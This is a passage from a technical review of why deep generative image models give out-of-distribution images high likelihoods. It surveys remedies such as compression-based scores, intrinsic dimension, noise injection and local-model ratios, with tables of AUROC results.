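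Havtorn and colleagues built a likelihood ratio that needs no second model. Their hierarchical VAE has several layers of hidden variables, with fine details in the lower layers and more abstract features in the higher ones. The score compares the usual likelihood bound with one in which the model predicts the lower layers from the higher ones instead of inferring them from the image. Predicting the lowest layer this way raised the average BPD of clothing images from 0.420 to 0.476 and that of digits from 0.317 to 0.601. The digits' original likelihood estimates had depended much more on details that the higher layers could not predict.

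At best, this score reached an AUROC of 0.984 on MNIST and 0.891 on SVHN. However, Havtorn and colleagues chose the number of replaced layers that worked best on each OOD dataset, so the evaluation still used some knowledge of the OOD data. They also expect the score to fail when the OOD data differ only in low-level details.

Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) connected these scores to classical statistics in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*. The standard likelihood-ratio test measures how much better a model could fit the new data if all its parameters were free to change. Likelihood regret measures the improvement from changing only the encoder, whereas the background ratio compares two fixed models. Refitting a whole network to one image is impractical, so Bergamin and colleagues used Rao's score test, which is based on the slope of the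 log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. A steep slope means that a small change in the parameters would make the model fit the input much better.

They combined this test with typicality by turning each result into a p-value, the share of in-distribution validation images with a score at least as extreme. Fisher's method then adds the logarithms:

X² = −2 · (log p₁ + log p₂)

If the two tests are independent, p-values of 0.05 and 0.10 give a combined p-value of about 0.03. Across five models for each task, the combined test had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.95 on MNIST and 0.68 to 0.87 on SVHN, without using a background model or any OOD data. Its AUROC stayed below 0.6 on CIFAR-100.

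The results also varied between models with similar test likelihoods, the usual measure of model quality. For two Glows trained on FashionMNIST with different optimisers, typicality detected digits with AUROCs of 0.699 and 0.481. Bergamin and colleagues found that such differences can arise even between checkpoints of a single model, so details of training may explain part of the disagreement between published scores.

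## Image complexity, entropy and intrinsic dimension (2019–2026)

In September 2019, Joan Serrà and colleagues argued in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* that an image's likelihood depends mostly on its complexity, which is a more general explanation than background pixels. On this account, house numbers receive higher likelihoods than photographs because they contain less detail.

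### Simpler images score higher

Serrà and colleagues scored twelve datasets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Single-colour images got the highest likelihoods, followed by Omniglot (handwritten characters), MNIST and FashionMNIST, which are greyscale sets with large black backgrounds. Random noise got the lowest.

Each noise image has a random value drawn separately for every pixel, while each flat image repeats one random colour everywhere. Any single pixel therefore has the same mean and variance in both datasets, which differ only in how well one pixel predicts the others. Yet the two datasets are at opposite ends of the ranking. The 2018 formula can't account for this because it compares the variances of separate pixels.

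In a second experiment, they averaged the noise over square blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide. Likelihood rose as the blocks grew and the image became simpler. But averaging also shrinks the variance, by a factor of four for blocks two pixels wide, so this experiment alone does not separate the effect of complexity from that of variance.

An ideal measure of complexity would be the length of the shortest program that outputs the image (its Kolmogorov complexity), but no algorithm can compute that. A lossless compressor gives an upper bound. Serrà and colleagues used PNG, JPEG2000 and the newer FLIF format, and divided the compressed size in bits by the number of values in the image, which gives the same units as BPD. Across all the datasets, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood ranged from −0.96 to −0.90 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and from −0.78 to −0.75 for models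 trained on FashionMNIST.

Compressed file size alone nearly reproduces the paradox. When Serrà and colleagues treated images with larger PNG files as more anomalous, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.077, compared with 0.083 for the likelihood of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, even though a PNG compressor contains no information about CIFAR-10. Glow's training did make a difference on other data, since its AUROC on traffic signs was 0.609, compared with 0.356 for file size.

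### Subtracting the compressed size

Their remedy subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the model's BPD:

S(x) = −(1/d) · log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here d is the number of values in the image, and a high S marks an anomaly. The score is a likelihood ratio, because every lossless code implies a probability distribution. A code that uses n bits for an image corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, just as a coin-flip sequence of length n has probability 2⁻ⁿ. If p₀ is the distribution implied by the compressor, then L(x) = −(1/d) · log₂ p₀(x), and

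S(x) = (1/d) · log₂ [p₀(x) / p(x)]

The compressor replaces the background model and needs no training. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 BPD under the model and 4.6 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.7. The photograph scores −1.1 and the house number −0.3, so the house number looks more anomalous despite its higher likelihood.

These are the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor:

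| Images scored | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction reverses the failure on SVHN, but with PixelCNN++ it barely helps on CIFAR-100 and makes detection worse on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Serrà and colleagues compared each dataset with CIFAR-10's training images, and with Glow even unseen CIFAR-10 images reached 0.618 (last row), so part of the 0.736 on CIFAR-100 comes from the images being new to the model rather than OOD.

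The choice of compressor can determine whether the score works, although Serrà and colleagues call it parameter-free. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

The correction can also damage detection that already works. A model trained on house numbers gives photographs low likelihoods partly because they are complex, and subtracting their large compressed size removes that evidence. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, measured an AUROC of 0.081 for the corrected score on this pair of datasets. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found a smaller drop, from 0.987 with plain likelihood to 0.771.

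### Entropy and the size of the gap

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem put the argument into general form in 2021. They took the split of the average log-likelihood into KL divergence and entropy, wrote it once for the in-distribution data P and once for the OOD data Q, and subtracted:

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

where p_θ is the model and H is the entropy. Bishop's method needs the left-hand side to be positive. If Q has much lower entropy than P, the gap can be negative even for a perfect model.

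For example, let P be a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and let the model match it exactly, so that KL(P ‖ p_θ) is zero. The OOD data follow a Gaussian with the same centre and half the variance. Then

KL(Q ‖ p_θ) = (3,072/2) · (0.5 − 1 − log 0.5) ≈ 297 nats

H(Q) − H(P) = (3,072/2) · log 0.5 ≈ −1,065 nats

The gap is 297 − 1,065 = −768 nats. The KL term is positive because the OOD data come from a different distribution, but the entropy difference is more than three times as large.

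A negative average gap doesn't by itself mean that most individual OOD inputs score higher. To get from the average to individual inputs, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. In the Gaussian example, the log-likelihood has a variance of 1,536 for in-distribution samples and 384 for OOD ones. The probability that a random in-distribution sample outscores a random OOD one, which is the AUROC, is therefore at most (1,536 + 384)/768², or 0.0033.

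The identity also shows why likelihood ratios help. If r is the reference model, the average log-ratio on the OOD data is

E_Q[log p_θ − log r] = KL(Q ‖ r) − KL(Q ‖ p_θ)

The entropy of the OOD distribution Q cancels in the likelihood ratio, but the ratio is low on OOD data only if the reference model r describes those data fairly well. JPEG2000 may have failed on digits because it encodes such small, plain images inefficiently, which makes KL(Q ‖ r) large.

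Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments because entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. They also concede that if photographs and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of photographs gives house numbers zero density, which makes KL(Q ‖ p_θ) infinite. Real models give house numbers nonzero density, so imperfect fit may be part of the cause. The problem doesn't arise in the example with two Gaussians because they overlap everywhere.

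### High density in a thin region

Kamkari and colleagues address the same difficulty by assuming that the two kinds of data do not overlap. In their account, a model that closely approximates the photographs can give house numbers a high density yet never generate them, because house numbers lie in a region so thin that even a very high density there adds up to almost no probability.

Local intrinsic dimension measures thinness as the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving the data. A circle drawn on a sheet of paper has a local intrinsic dimension of 1 at every point, although the paper has two dimensions. Images likewise occupy a small part of the space of all pixel values, and simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones.

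A model in three dimensions illustrates the argument. It mixes two distant Gaussians:

- The first has nearly all the probability and is shaped like a sheet, with a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third.
- The second has a probability of only δ and is shaped like a wire, with a standard deviation of σ in one direction and ε in the other two.

The density at the centre of each is proportional to its probability divided by the product of its three standard deviations. The wire's density is therefore higher by a factor of about δσ/ε. With σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁸ and δ = 10⁻⁶, it is 100 times higher, but only one sample in a million comes from the wire. Each further dimension that the OOD data lack would multiply the density by another σ/ε.

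This also explains the asymmetry between datasets. If the OOD data had a higher intrinsic dimension than the training data, a high density over them would cover a large volume and therefore hold a lot of probability. The model would then generate such images, but it does not.

Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension at an image using the trained model itself. For a flow, they compute how far the image moves relative to a small step along each independent direction in latent space, and count the directions in which this ratio exceeds a threshold τ. (The ratios are the singular values of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives.) For a diffusion model, they add slight noise to the image many times. At each noisy copy, the network estimates the direction in which the density rises fastest, which should point back towards the data. The number of independent directions among these estimates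 is the number of independent directions leading away from the data, so they subtract it from d to get the dimension at the image. They set τ using only training images.

One detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high. For flows trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.063 with likelihood alone to 0.936, but the AUROC on CelebA was only 0.655. For flows trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST rose from 0.073 to 0.951. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar results, with 0.944 on SVHN and 0.648 on CelebA.

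These numbers somewhat overstate the method's performance. A detector with two thresholds has many possible settings for each false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues calculate the AUROC from the best of them, which requires labelled OOD data. Setting the dimension threshold to zero recovers the plain likelihood test, so by this measure the method can never do worse than likelihood, but that guarantee does not hold if both thresholds must be fixed in advance.

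Kamkari and colleagues also found that models often give their own generated images lower likelihoods than OOD images, even when trained on MNIST, which had seemed free of the paradox. They argue that this is evidence against poor fit as the cause of the paradox. But a perfect model's samples would have the same distribution of likelihoods as real in-distribution images. The generated images usually had lower likelihoods than the real ones, so the models did not fit perfectly.

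Kamkari and colleagues' account shows how a model can assign high density to images of house numbers yet never generate them. It does not explain why the density is high there rather than in some other thin region. For that, they rely on earlier work on how flows respond to local pixel patterns.

### Simple images in a flow's latent space

Osada and colleagues studied how image complexity affects the two terms of a flow's log-likelihood, the latent log-density and the log-determinant. They added noise to CIFAR-10 images to make them more complex, or averaged blocks of pixels to make them simpler, and passed them through five kinds of flow trained on CIFAR-10. Simpler images had latent vectors closer to the centre of the latent distribution, where the density is highest. In the three flows whose log-determinant varies between images, the log-determinant was also higher for simpler images.

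This could explain why the test based on a latent vector's distance from the centre fails on house-number images. Typical CIFAR-10 vectors lie at a radius of about 55.4. Osada and colleagues suggest that house-number images would lie further out because they are unfamiliar, but that their simplicity moves them inwards and they happen to end up at the same radius. Even simpler images lie well inside that radius, so the test detects them. The explanation fits the measurements, but nobody can observe where the house-number images would lie without the effect of their simplicity.

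Their detector fits a mixture of Gaussians to the compressed size and latent log-likelihood of each training image. It can then flag an image whose latent likelihood is unusual for its complexity, instead of subtracting one from the other at a fixed rate. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.915 on SVHN and 0.832 on CelebA. With ResFlow, another flow, it was 0.935 and 0.999.

Osada and colleagues also tried to extend the explanation to PixelCNN++, but the baseline in that experiment looks wrong. Plain likelihood has an AUROC of 0.834 on SVHN when the model is trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.019 with the datasets swapped, the opposite of what other studies found. Reversing the sign of the score would change 0.834 to 0.166, close to the 0.158 that Hendrycks and his co-authors measured, and 0.019 to 0.981, better than the new detector's 0.915. Osada and colleagues acknowledge that they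 tested only differences between whole datasets, not new objects in otherwise similar images.

### Raising the entropy with noise

If low entropy causes the reversal, adding noise to the OOD data should undo it. In the Gaussian example, noise with a variance of 0.5 restores the full variance of 1 and closes the 768-nat gap. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) tested this on real images by adding noise only to SVHN. For Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the AUROC approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.01, or roughly 2.5 of the 256 brightness levels.

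A deployed detector doesn't know which inputs are OOD, so it can't add noise only to those. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), adds more noise to images that look less familiar:

1. A classifier network pretrained on ImageNet converts each training image into a list of features, which the method stores.
2. For a new image, the method finds the highest cosine similarity λ between its features and any stored list.
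3. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of α(1 − λ), where α is 0.4.
4. The flow computes the likelihood of the noisy image, and a low value marks it as OOD.

An image with λ = 0.9 receives noise of 0.04, about ten brightness levels, and one with λ = 0.5 receives five times as much.

Kim and Yoon also tested a version that throws the image away. The flow receives nothing but noise, whose strength depends on λ. The table gives AUROCs for ResFlow:

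| Training data → OOD data | Likelihood | Complexity score | SPEM | Noise only | λ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
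| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The noise-only version can detect out-of-distribution data without the image because the likelihood of pure noise falls as the noise gets stronger, and the strength depends only on λ. The flow therefore just converts λ into a likelihood, and the pretrained classifier does all the detecting. That explains why λ alone did at least as well as the noise-only version on nearly every pair. Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat λ alone, but take the result as evidence that entropy, not content, governs a flow's likelihoods. The result confirms that noise can dominate a likelihood, but it doesn't compare entropy with content, because an input of pure noise has no content.

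A test of whether the flow adds anything replaced λ with random numbers that separated the two datasets only moderately. For a flow trained on SVHN, λ alone then scored 0.759 on CIFAR-10, while SPEM scored 0.816. The gain must come from the flow, because these values of λ were unrelated to the image. But plain likelihood scores 0.997 on the same pair, so when the similarity signal is weak, the noise it adds can hide much of what the flow already detects.

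With SVHN as training data, the complexity score reached 0.991 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.081 and 0.771 in the two 2024 studies. Its performance on easy pairs evidently depends heavily on the flow and implementation details.

### Tables of data

Most of this evidence comes from small images, but in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained a simple flow on 47 tabular datasets. Ranking records by plain likelihood gave an average AUROC of 0.858, higher than any of the 13 other detectors they tried. The AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast (0.465), where eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5.

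They argue that an AUROC below 0.5 can simply mean that a dataset is difficult, so they define the paradox by comparing the likelihood with other detectors. The paradox occurs when more than a given share of those detectors outperform the likelihood and the smallest of their leads exceeds a set margin. This definition is demanding because one detector with a tiny lead rules the paradox out, as happened with yeast. The conclusion doesn't depend on the definition, though, because no other detector outperformed the flow by more than 0.166 on any dataset.

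Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images partly to the number of dimensions. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If every dimension contributes a similar entropy difference, the likelihood gap grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. They tested this by reducing images to a smaller number of roughly independent components. For a flow trained on CelebA, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.121 with 1,024 components to 0.471 with 30. For one trained on CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.084 to 0.349.

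Even with 30 components, the ranking was still reversed. The same happens in the Gaussian example, where OOD data with half the variance would give an AUROC of 0.145 in ten dimensions and 0.333 in two. Fewer dimensions weaken the reversal, but the direction of the ranking depends on which data have lower entropy. Anomalies in tables are often extreme or scattered values, which would tend to have higher entropy than normal records. This difference in entropy may matter as much as the number of columns.

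The other reason is that neighbouring pixels are much more correlated than columns in a table. To measure this, Kim and colleagues divided each dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of values in each example. The ratio was 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for SVHN, compared with 0.70 for a table of gamma-ray telescope readings and 0.42 for a table of satellite measurements.

### Explanation or restatement

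Image complexity predicts which datasets will get likelihoods that are too high, but whether it explains why is less clear. Bits per dimension (BPD) is a measure of compressed size, so saying that simple images get high likelihoods is close to saying that images that compress well with PNG also compress well with Glow.

The statement is still informative, however, because a model can give a simple input a very low likelihood. For the earlier source that emits A three times in four, a long run of Bs is as simple as a long run of As, but the correct model uses 2 bits for every B and 0.415 for every A. If image models were this specialised, images of house numbers would get low likelihoods however simple they were. Image models behave more like general-purpose compressors, which is a property of the networks.

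In the identity, H(Q) − H(P) depends only on the data, while KL(Q ‖ p_θ) also depends on the model. In the 2018 experiment, using the CIFAR-10 model for house numbers added only 0.332 bits per dimension, and image complexity does not explain why this increase was so small.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, show that the preference for simple images depends little on the training data. They ranked CIFAR-10's test images by the density each model assigned and compared the rankings using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order. PixelCNN++ had a correlation of 0.89 with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and 0.90 with JPEG file size. They then retrained models on only the CIFAR-10 training image with the lowest density, a complicated picture. A Glow trained on this image still ranked the test images much as the original Glow had, with correlations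 of 0.84 to 0.89. The preference therefore can't come from an abundance of simple images in the training set.

Lu and colleagues also report that a correction for JPEG size, modelled on that of Serrà and colleagues, did not remove the preference for simple images. The corrected Glow score correlated with JPEG size at 0.96, more strongly than the uncorrected PixelCNN++ score did. This is strange, because the correction should cancel the influence of file size, and the finding needs independent confirmation. Lu and colleagues do not claim to know why networks favour simple images.

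Network design is one possible cause of the reversal. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) reports that the reversal is less severe in flows built from dense networks, whose architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours, than in PixelCNN, RealNVP and Glow. Image complexity alone would not predict this difference, because it is the same whichever model scores the images.

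## Local pixel correlations and the architecture of image models (2019–2021)

A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 encodes house numbers with only a small penalty, which image complexity does not explain. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups traced the small penalty to the way image networks predict pixels. The networks rely mostly on neighbouring pixels, which are related in much the same way in all natural images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) showed how this happens inside a flow in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*.

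### What a coupling layer predicts

Maximum likelihood alone does not determine which unfamiliar images get high likelihood, as the earlier mixture of two good models illustrated. The solution that training finds depends on the network's inductive biases, the preferences built into its architecture and training procedure.

A coupling layer in RealNVP uses the copied part of the image, x_id, to shift and scale the other part, x_change:

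y_change = (x_change + t(x_id)) · exp(s(x_id))

A large s raises the log-determinant and therefore the likelihood. But it also magnifies y_change, which pushes the latent vector away from the centre of its Gaussian and lowers the likelihood. The layer can use a large s without making y_change large only if x_change + t is close to zero, so −t must be an accurate prediction of the masked pixels.

For example, suppose the layer's output goes straight to a standard Gaussian and the prediction error has a typical size of σ. Each masked value then contributes, up to a constant, an average of

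s − ½ σ² e^(2s)

This is highest when s = −log σ. If the error halves from 0.1 to 0.05, the best s rises from 2.30 to 3.00, a gain of log 2 nats, or 1 bit, for every value the layer predicts.

The mask determines which pixels the layer can use. RealNVP's checkerboard mask hides every other pixel, so each masked pixel has visible neighbours on all sides. Its channel-wise mask is applied after each 2 × 2 block of pixels is rearranged into four channels, so hiding some of the channels also leaves visible pixels nearby. In almost any natural image, those neighbours predict the masked pixel well.

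Kirichenko and colleagues plotted s and t for a small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST. The model predicted the masked pixels of MNIST digits as easily as those of clothing. The s values were largest in the background and in big single-colour patches, where a pixel nearly always matches its neighbours. This provides a mechanism for the earlier findings about backgrounds and image complexity, since simple images contain more of these patches.

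In another experiment, the researchers used a RealNVP flow trained on CelebA to convert images of house numbers into latent vectors. They replaced the latent values in a central 10 × 10 square with fresh noise and ran the flow in reverse. A face appeared in the square, while the rest of the image hardly changed. The network had therefore learned what faces look like, but this had too little effect on the likelihood to make house numbers unlikely.

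### Information passed between layers

Neighbouring pixels are not the only problem, because a flow can reconstruct masked pixels even when the mask hides a whole half of the image. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer RealNVP on FashionMNIST, with each layer predicting the bottom half from the top half or the reverse. The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, but the second and third layers reconstructed their masked halves almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits.

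A network trained only on clothing cannot predict the top of a digit from its bottom alone. The second layer can still predict the top because the first layer changes the bottom half by an amount that depends on the top half, and so stores information about the top half there. The second layer in turn stores information about the bottom half, which the third layer uses. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation. They suspect it also happens with the standard masks, where it is harder to see.

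### Changing the masks and the prediction network

To hinder co-adaptation, they designed a cycle mask, which divides the image into four quadrants. Each layer transforms one quadrant using only the previous quadrant, so information about a quadrant must pass through the other three before it can help predict that quadrant. They compared this mask with the others in RealNVPs of the same size, each with eight coupling layers.

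They also tried a bottleneck in the network that computes s and t. A pair of dense layers compresses the network's internal signal to l numbers and expands it again. With a small l, the network cannot copy fine detail from its input to its output. They set l to 10, 50 and 100 for FashionMNIST, and to 30, 80 and 150 for CelebA.

| Change to RealNVP | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
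|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | MNIST scores higher | SVHN scores higher |
| Horizontal mask | MNIST still higher on average, but ranking improves | SVHN still higher on average, but ranking improves |
| Cycle mask | FashionMNIST higher on average | Nearly equal, SVHN slightly higher |
| Bottleneck | FashionMNIST higher, with less overlap at l = 10 and 50 than at 100 | Ranking improves, SVHN slightly higher |

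Kirichenko and colleagues published histograms for these experiments but no AUROCs, so the improvements are hard to compare with other methods. Their standard RealNVP, trained on the same datasets, had an AUROC of 0.108 on MNIST and 0.063 on SVHN. None of the changes fully corrected the ranking for faces and house numbers.

The bottleneck result on FashionMNIST is the most informative because it shows that the improvement did not come from a worse fit to the training data. As l decreased, the likelihood of the digits fell while that of the clothing stayed the same.

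The failure was not due to a lack of capacity either, since a RealNVP trained to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another separated the two clearly. But this separation did not generalize to other datasets. A flow trained to give CIFAR-10 high likelihood and CelebA low likelihood still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure probably worked better because its web images were much more varied than a single dataset of faces.

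The NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer of *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* praised its insight into coupling layers but asked that the paper state clearly that it concerned one specific type of flow. The request was fair, because PixelCNN and VAEs have no coupling layers and show the same reversal. Kim and Yoon also found it in their experiments with ResFlow, a flow built in a different way. Co-adaptation between coupling layers therefore can't be the general cause, but prediction from neighbouring pixels could be, because every successful image model does it in some form.

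### How much of the likelihood is local

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, measured how well local information alone reproduces a flow's likelihoods. For a crude first score, they took the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, looked up how common that difference is, and added the log-probabilities over the image. The resulting ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images had a correlation of more than 0.83 with Glow's. Small Glows that processed each 8 × 8 patch separately had a correlation of more than 0.95 with the full model.

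The training data had very little effect on the likelihoods that Glow models assigned. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glows on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, and the likelihood rankings from every pair of models had a correlation above 0.96. The Glow trained on 80 Million Tiny Images gave CIFAR-10 images 3.41 BPD, almost the same as the 3.40 from a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

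They also separated an image's texture from its subject with a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitudes of the waves determine how much coarse and fine detail there is, and their phases determine where the edges fall. An image that combines the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another looks like the picture that supplied the phases. But the likelihoods of these combined images had a correlation of more than 0.8 with those of the pictures that supplied the amplitudes, and less than 0.05 with those of the pictures that supplied the phases.

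In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Mingtian Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test with autoregressive models. An ordinary PixelCNN can use all earlier pixels to predict the next one, but their local version can use only those within h rows and columns, or 24 pixels when h = 3. The local model's samples have plausible textures but no recognisable objects.

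| Trained on | Images scored | BPD, full model | BPD, local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |

Raw storage takes 8 bits per value, so the full model saves 4.88 bits on CIFAR-10 and the local model saves 4.75, or 97% as much. Everything the full model has learned about shapes and objects saves another 0.13 BPD on photographs and nothing on house numbers. This favours the photographs, as Bishop's method requires, but it only reduces the lead of the house numbers from 1.12 BPD to 0.99.

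Widening the neighbourhood helped only on data like the training set. For models trained on FashionMNIST, increasing the neighbourhood size h from 2 to 5 improved the score on clothing images from 2.93 to 2.88 BPD but worsened it on digits from 1.48 to 1.51. Relationships between distant pixels seem to be specific to a dataset, while those between close neighbours transfer to other datasets.

This transfer is an advantage for compression. Zhang and colleagues turned the local model into a lossless compressor called NeLLoC. Its 2.75-megabyte network, trained on CIFAR-10's small images, compressed full-size ImageNet photographs to 3.24 BPD, compared with 3.51 for FLIF and 5.12 for PNG. *Parallel Neural Local Lossless Compression* (2022) continued this work. A good general-purpose compressor should give unfamiliar images high likelihood, which a good anomaly detector should not do.

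### Removing the shared part

If local features carry most of the likelihood and are common to all images, dividing them out should leave a better detector. Zhang and colleagues assume that the full model p_f is a product of a local model p_l and a non-local one p_nl, scaled by a constant Z so that it integrates to one:

p_f(x) = p_l(x) · p_nl(x) / Z

Rearranging gives p_nl(x) = Z · p_f(x)/p_l(x). Z is the same for every image, so ranking images by the ratio of the full model to the local one gives the same order as ranking them by the non-local model. The full model is a product of the local and non-local models, so an image needs a reasonable score from both, and good texture can't make up for the wrong shapes.

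The averages in the table show why the ratio works. The full model's advantage on CIFAR-10 is 0.13 BPD, or about 400 bits per image, compared with about 60 bits on CelebA and zero on SVHN. The AUROC rose from 0.113 to 0.969 on SVHN, from 0.602 to 0.949 on CelebA, and from 0.074 to 1.000 for the clothing model on MNIST. Unlike the background-model ratio, this method needs no random corruption of the training images, but it still requires choosing h. If h is too large, the two models become the same and the ratio carries no information. Zhang and colleagues left out CIFAR-100 because it shares some content with CIFAR-10, so their results omit the hardest common test.

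Schirrmeister and colleagues divide the likelihood from a Glow model trained on the in-distribution data by the likelihood from a Glow model trained on a million general web pictures. They describe a hierarchy of distributions, in which CIFAR-10 is a special case of natural images. Dividing by the second likelihood should cancel the contribution of features that all images share.

Their other method uses a hierarchy of features within a single Glow. The network processes a colour image in three stages, on grids of 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 positions. After each of the first two stages, half of the values leave as finished latent values and the rest continue. The log-likelihood is then a sum of three contributions:

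log p(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + c₃(x)

Each contribution is the sum of the latent log-density and the log-determinant from one stage. The last stage handles only 768 of the 3,072 values, but these determine what the image shows. When Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the last-stage values of a CIFAR-10 image with the earlier values of a house number and inverted the network, the result showed the CIFAR-10 object. The last stage's contribution, c₃, had an average correlation of only 0.26 across Glows trained on different datasets, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood. The researchers therefore used c₃ alone as a score.

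These are the AUROCs for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the model also trained on the web pictures as outliers, with a loss that penalises it for giving them likelihoods close to or above the reference model's.

| OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio to PNG | Ratio to general Glow | Last stage only | Likelihood after outlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.929 | 0.955 |
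| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.600 | 0.849 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.828 | 0.949 |

Both unsupervised methods correct the reversal on SVHN, but CIFAR-100 remains difficult. With the two datasets swapped, the ratio to the general Glow reached only 0.528. The 0.849 after outlier training needs some caution because the training outliers and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images.

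The reference model also needs the same design as the main one, because their biases are then more similar and cancel better. When Schirrmeister and colleagues divided the Glow likelihood by that of a PixelCNN++ trained on the same web pictures, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.166. PixelCNN++ improves on Glow much more for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN, so the division lowered the scores of CIFAR-10 images relative to those of SVHN.

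A general reference can still be useful for unusual images. In a test on brain scans, the researchers treated one type of magnetic resonance image as familiar and three others as OOD. The AUROC was 0.533 for likelihood alone, 0.683 with the Glow trained on web pictures as the reference, and 0.783 with a Glow trained on all four types of scan. The training data for that last reference therefore included unlabeled scans of the OOD types.

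### Upper layers of hierarchical VAEs

Havtorn and colleagues found a similar hierarchy in VAEs. They trained one hierarchical VAE on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, gave both the same images, and compared the features at each layer. The features correlated strongly in the early layers and more weakly in the later ones. When a model trained on CelebA reconstructed an image of a man in sunglasses from progressively higher layers, the sunglasses first became ordinary glasses and then disappeared. The higher layers kept what was typical of the dataset and lost the details of the individual image.

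The usual likelihood bound gives the upper layers little weight. The bound's KL term is a sum over layers, and a layer's contribution tends to grow with its number of hidden variables. Most hierarchical VAEs have fewer hidden variables in their upper layers, so the lower layers contribute most of the sum.

The score of Havtorn and colleagues, introduced earlier, subtracts from the usual bound, L, the bound in which the model predicts the lowest k layers from those above, L^{>k}:

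score(x) = L(x) − L^{>k}(x)

As in likelihood regret, the subtraction cancels log p(x). The remainder measures how poorly the top-down predictions fit the image, so a high score indicates an anomaly.

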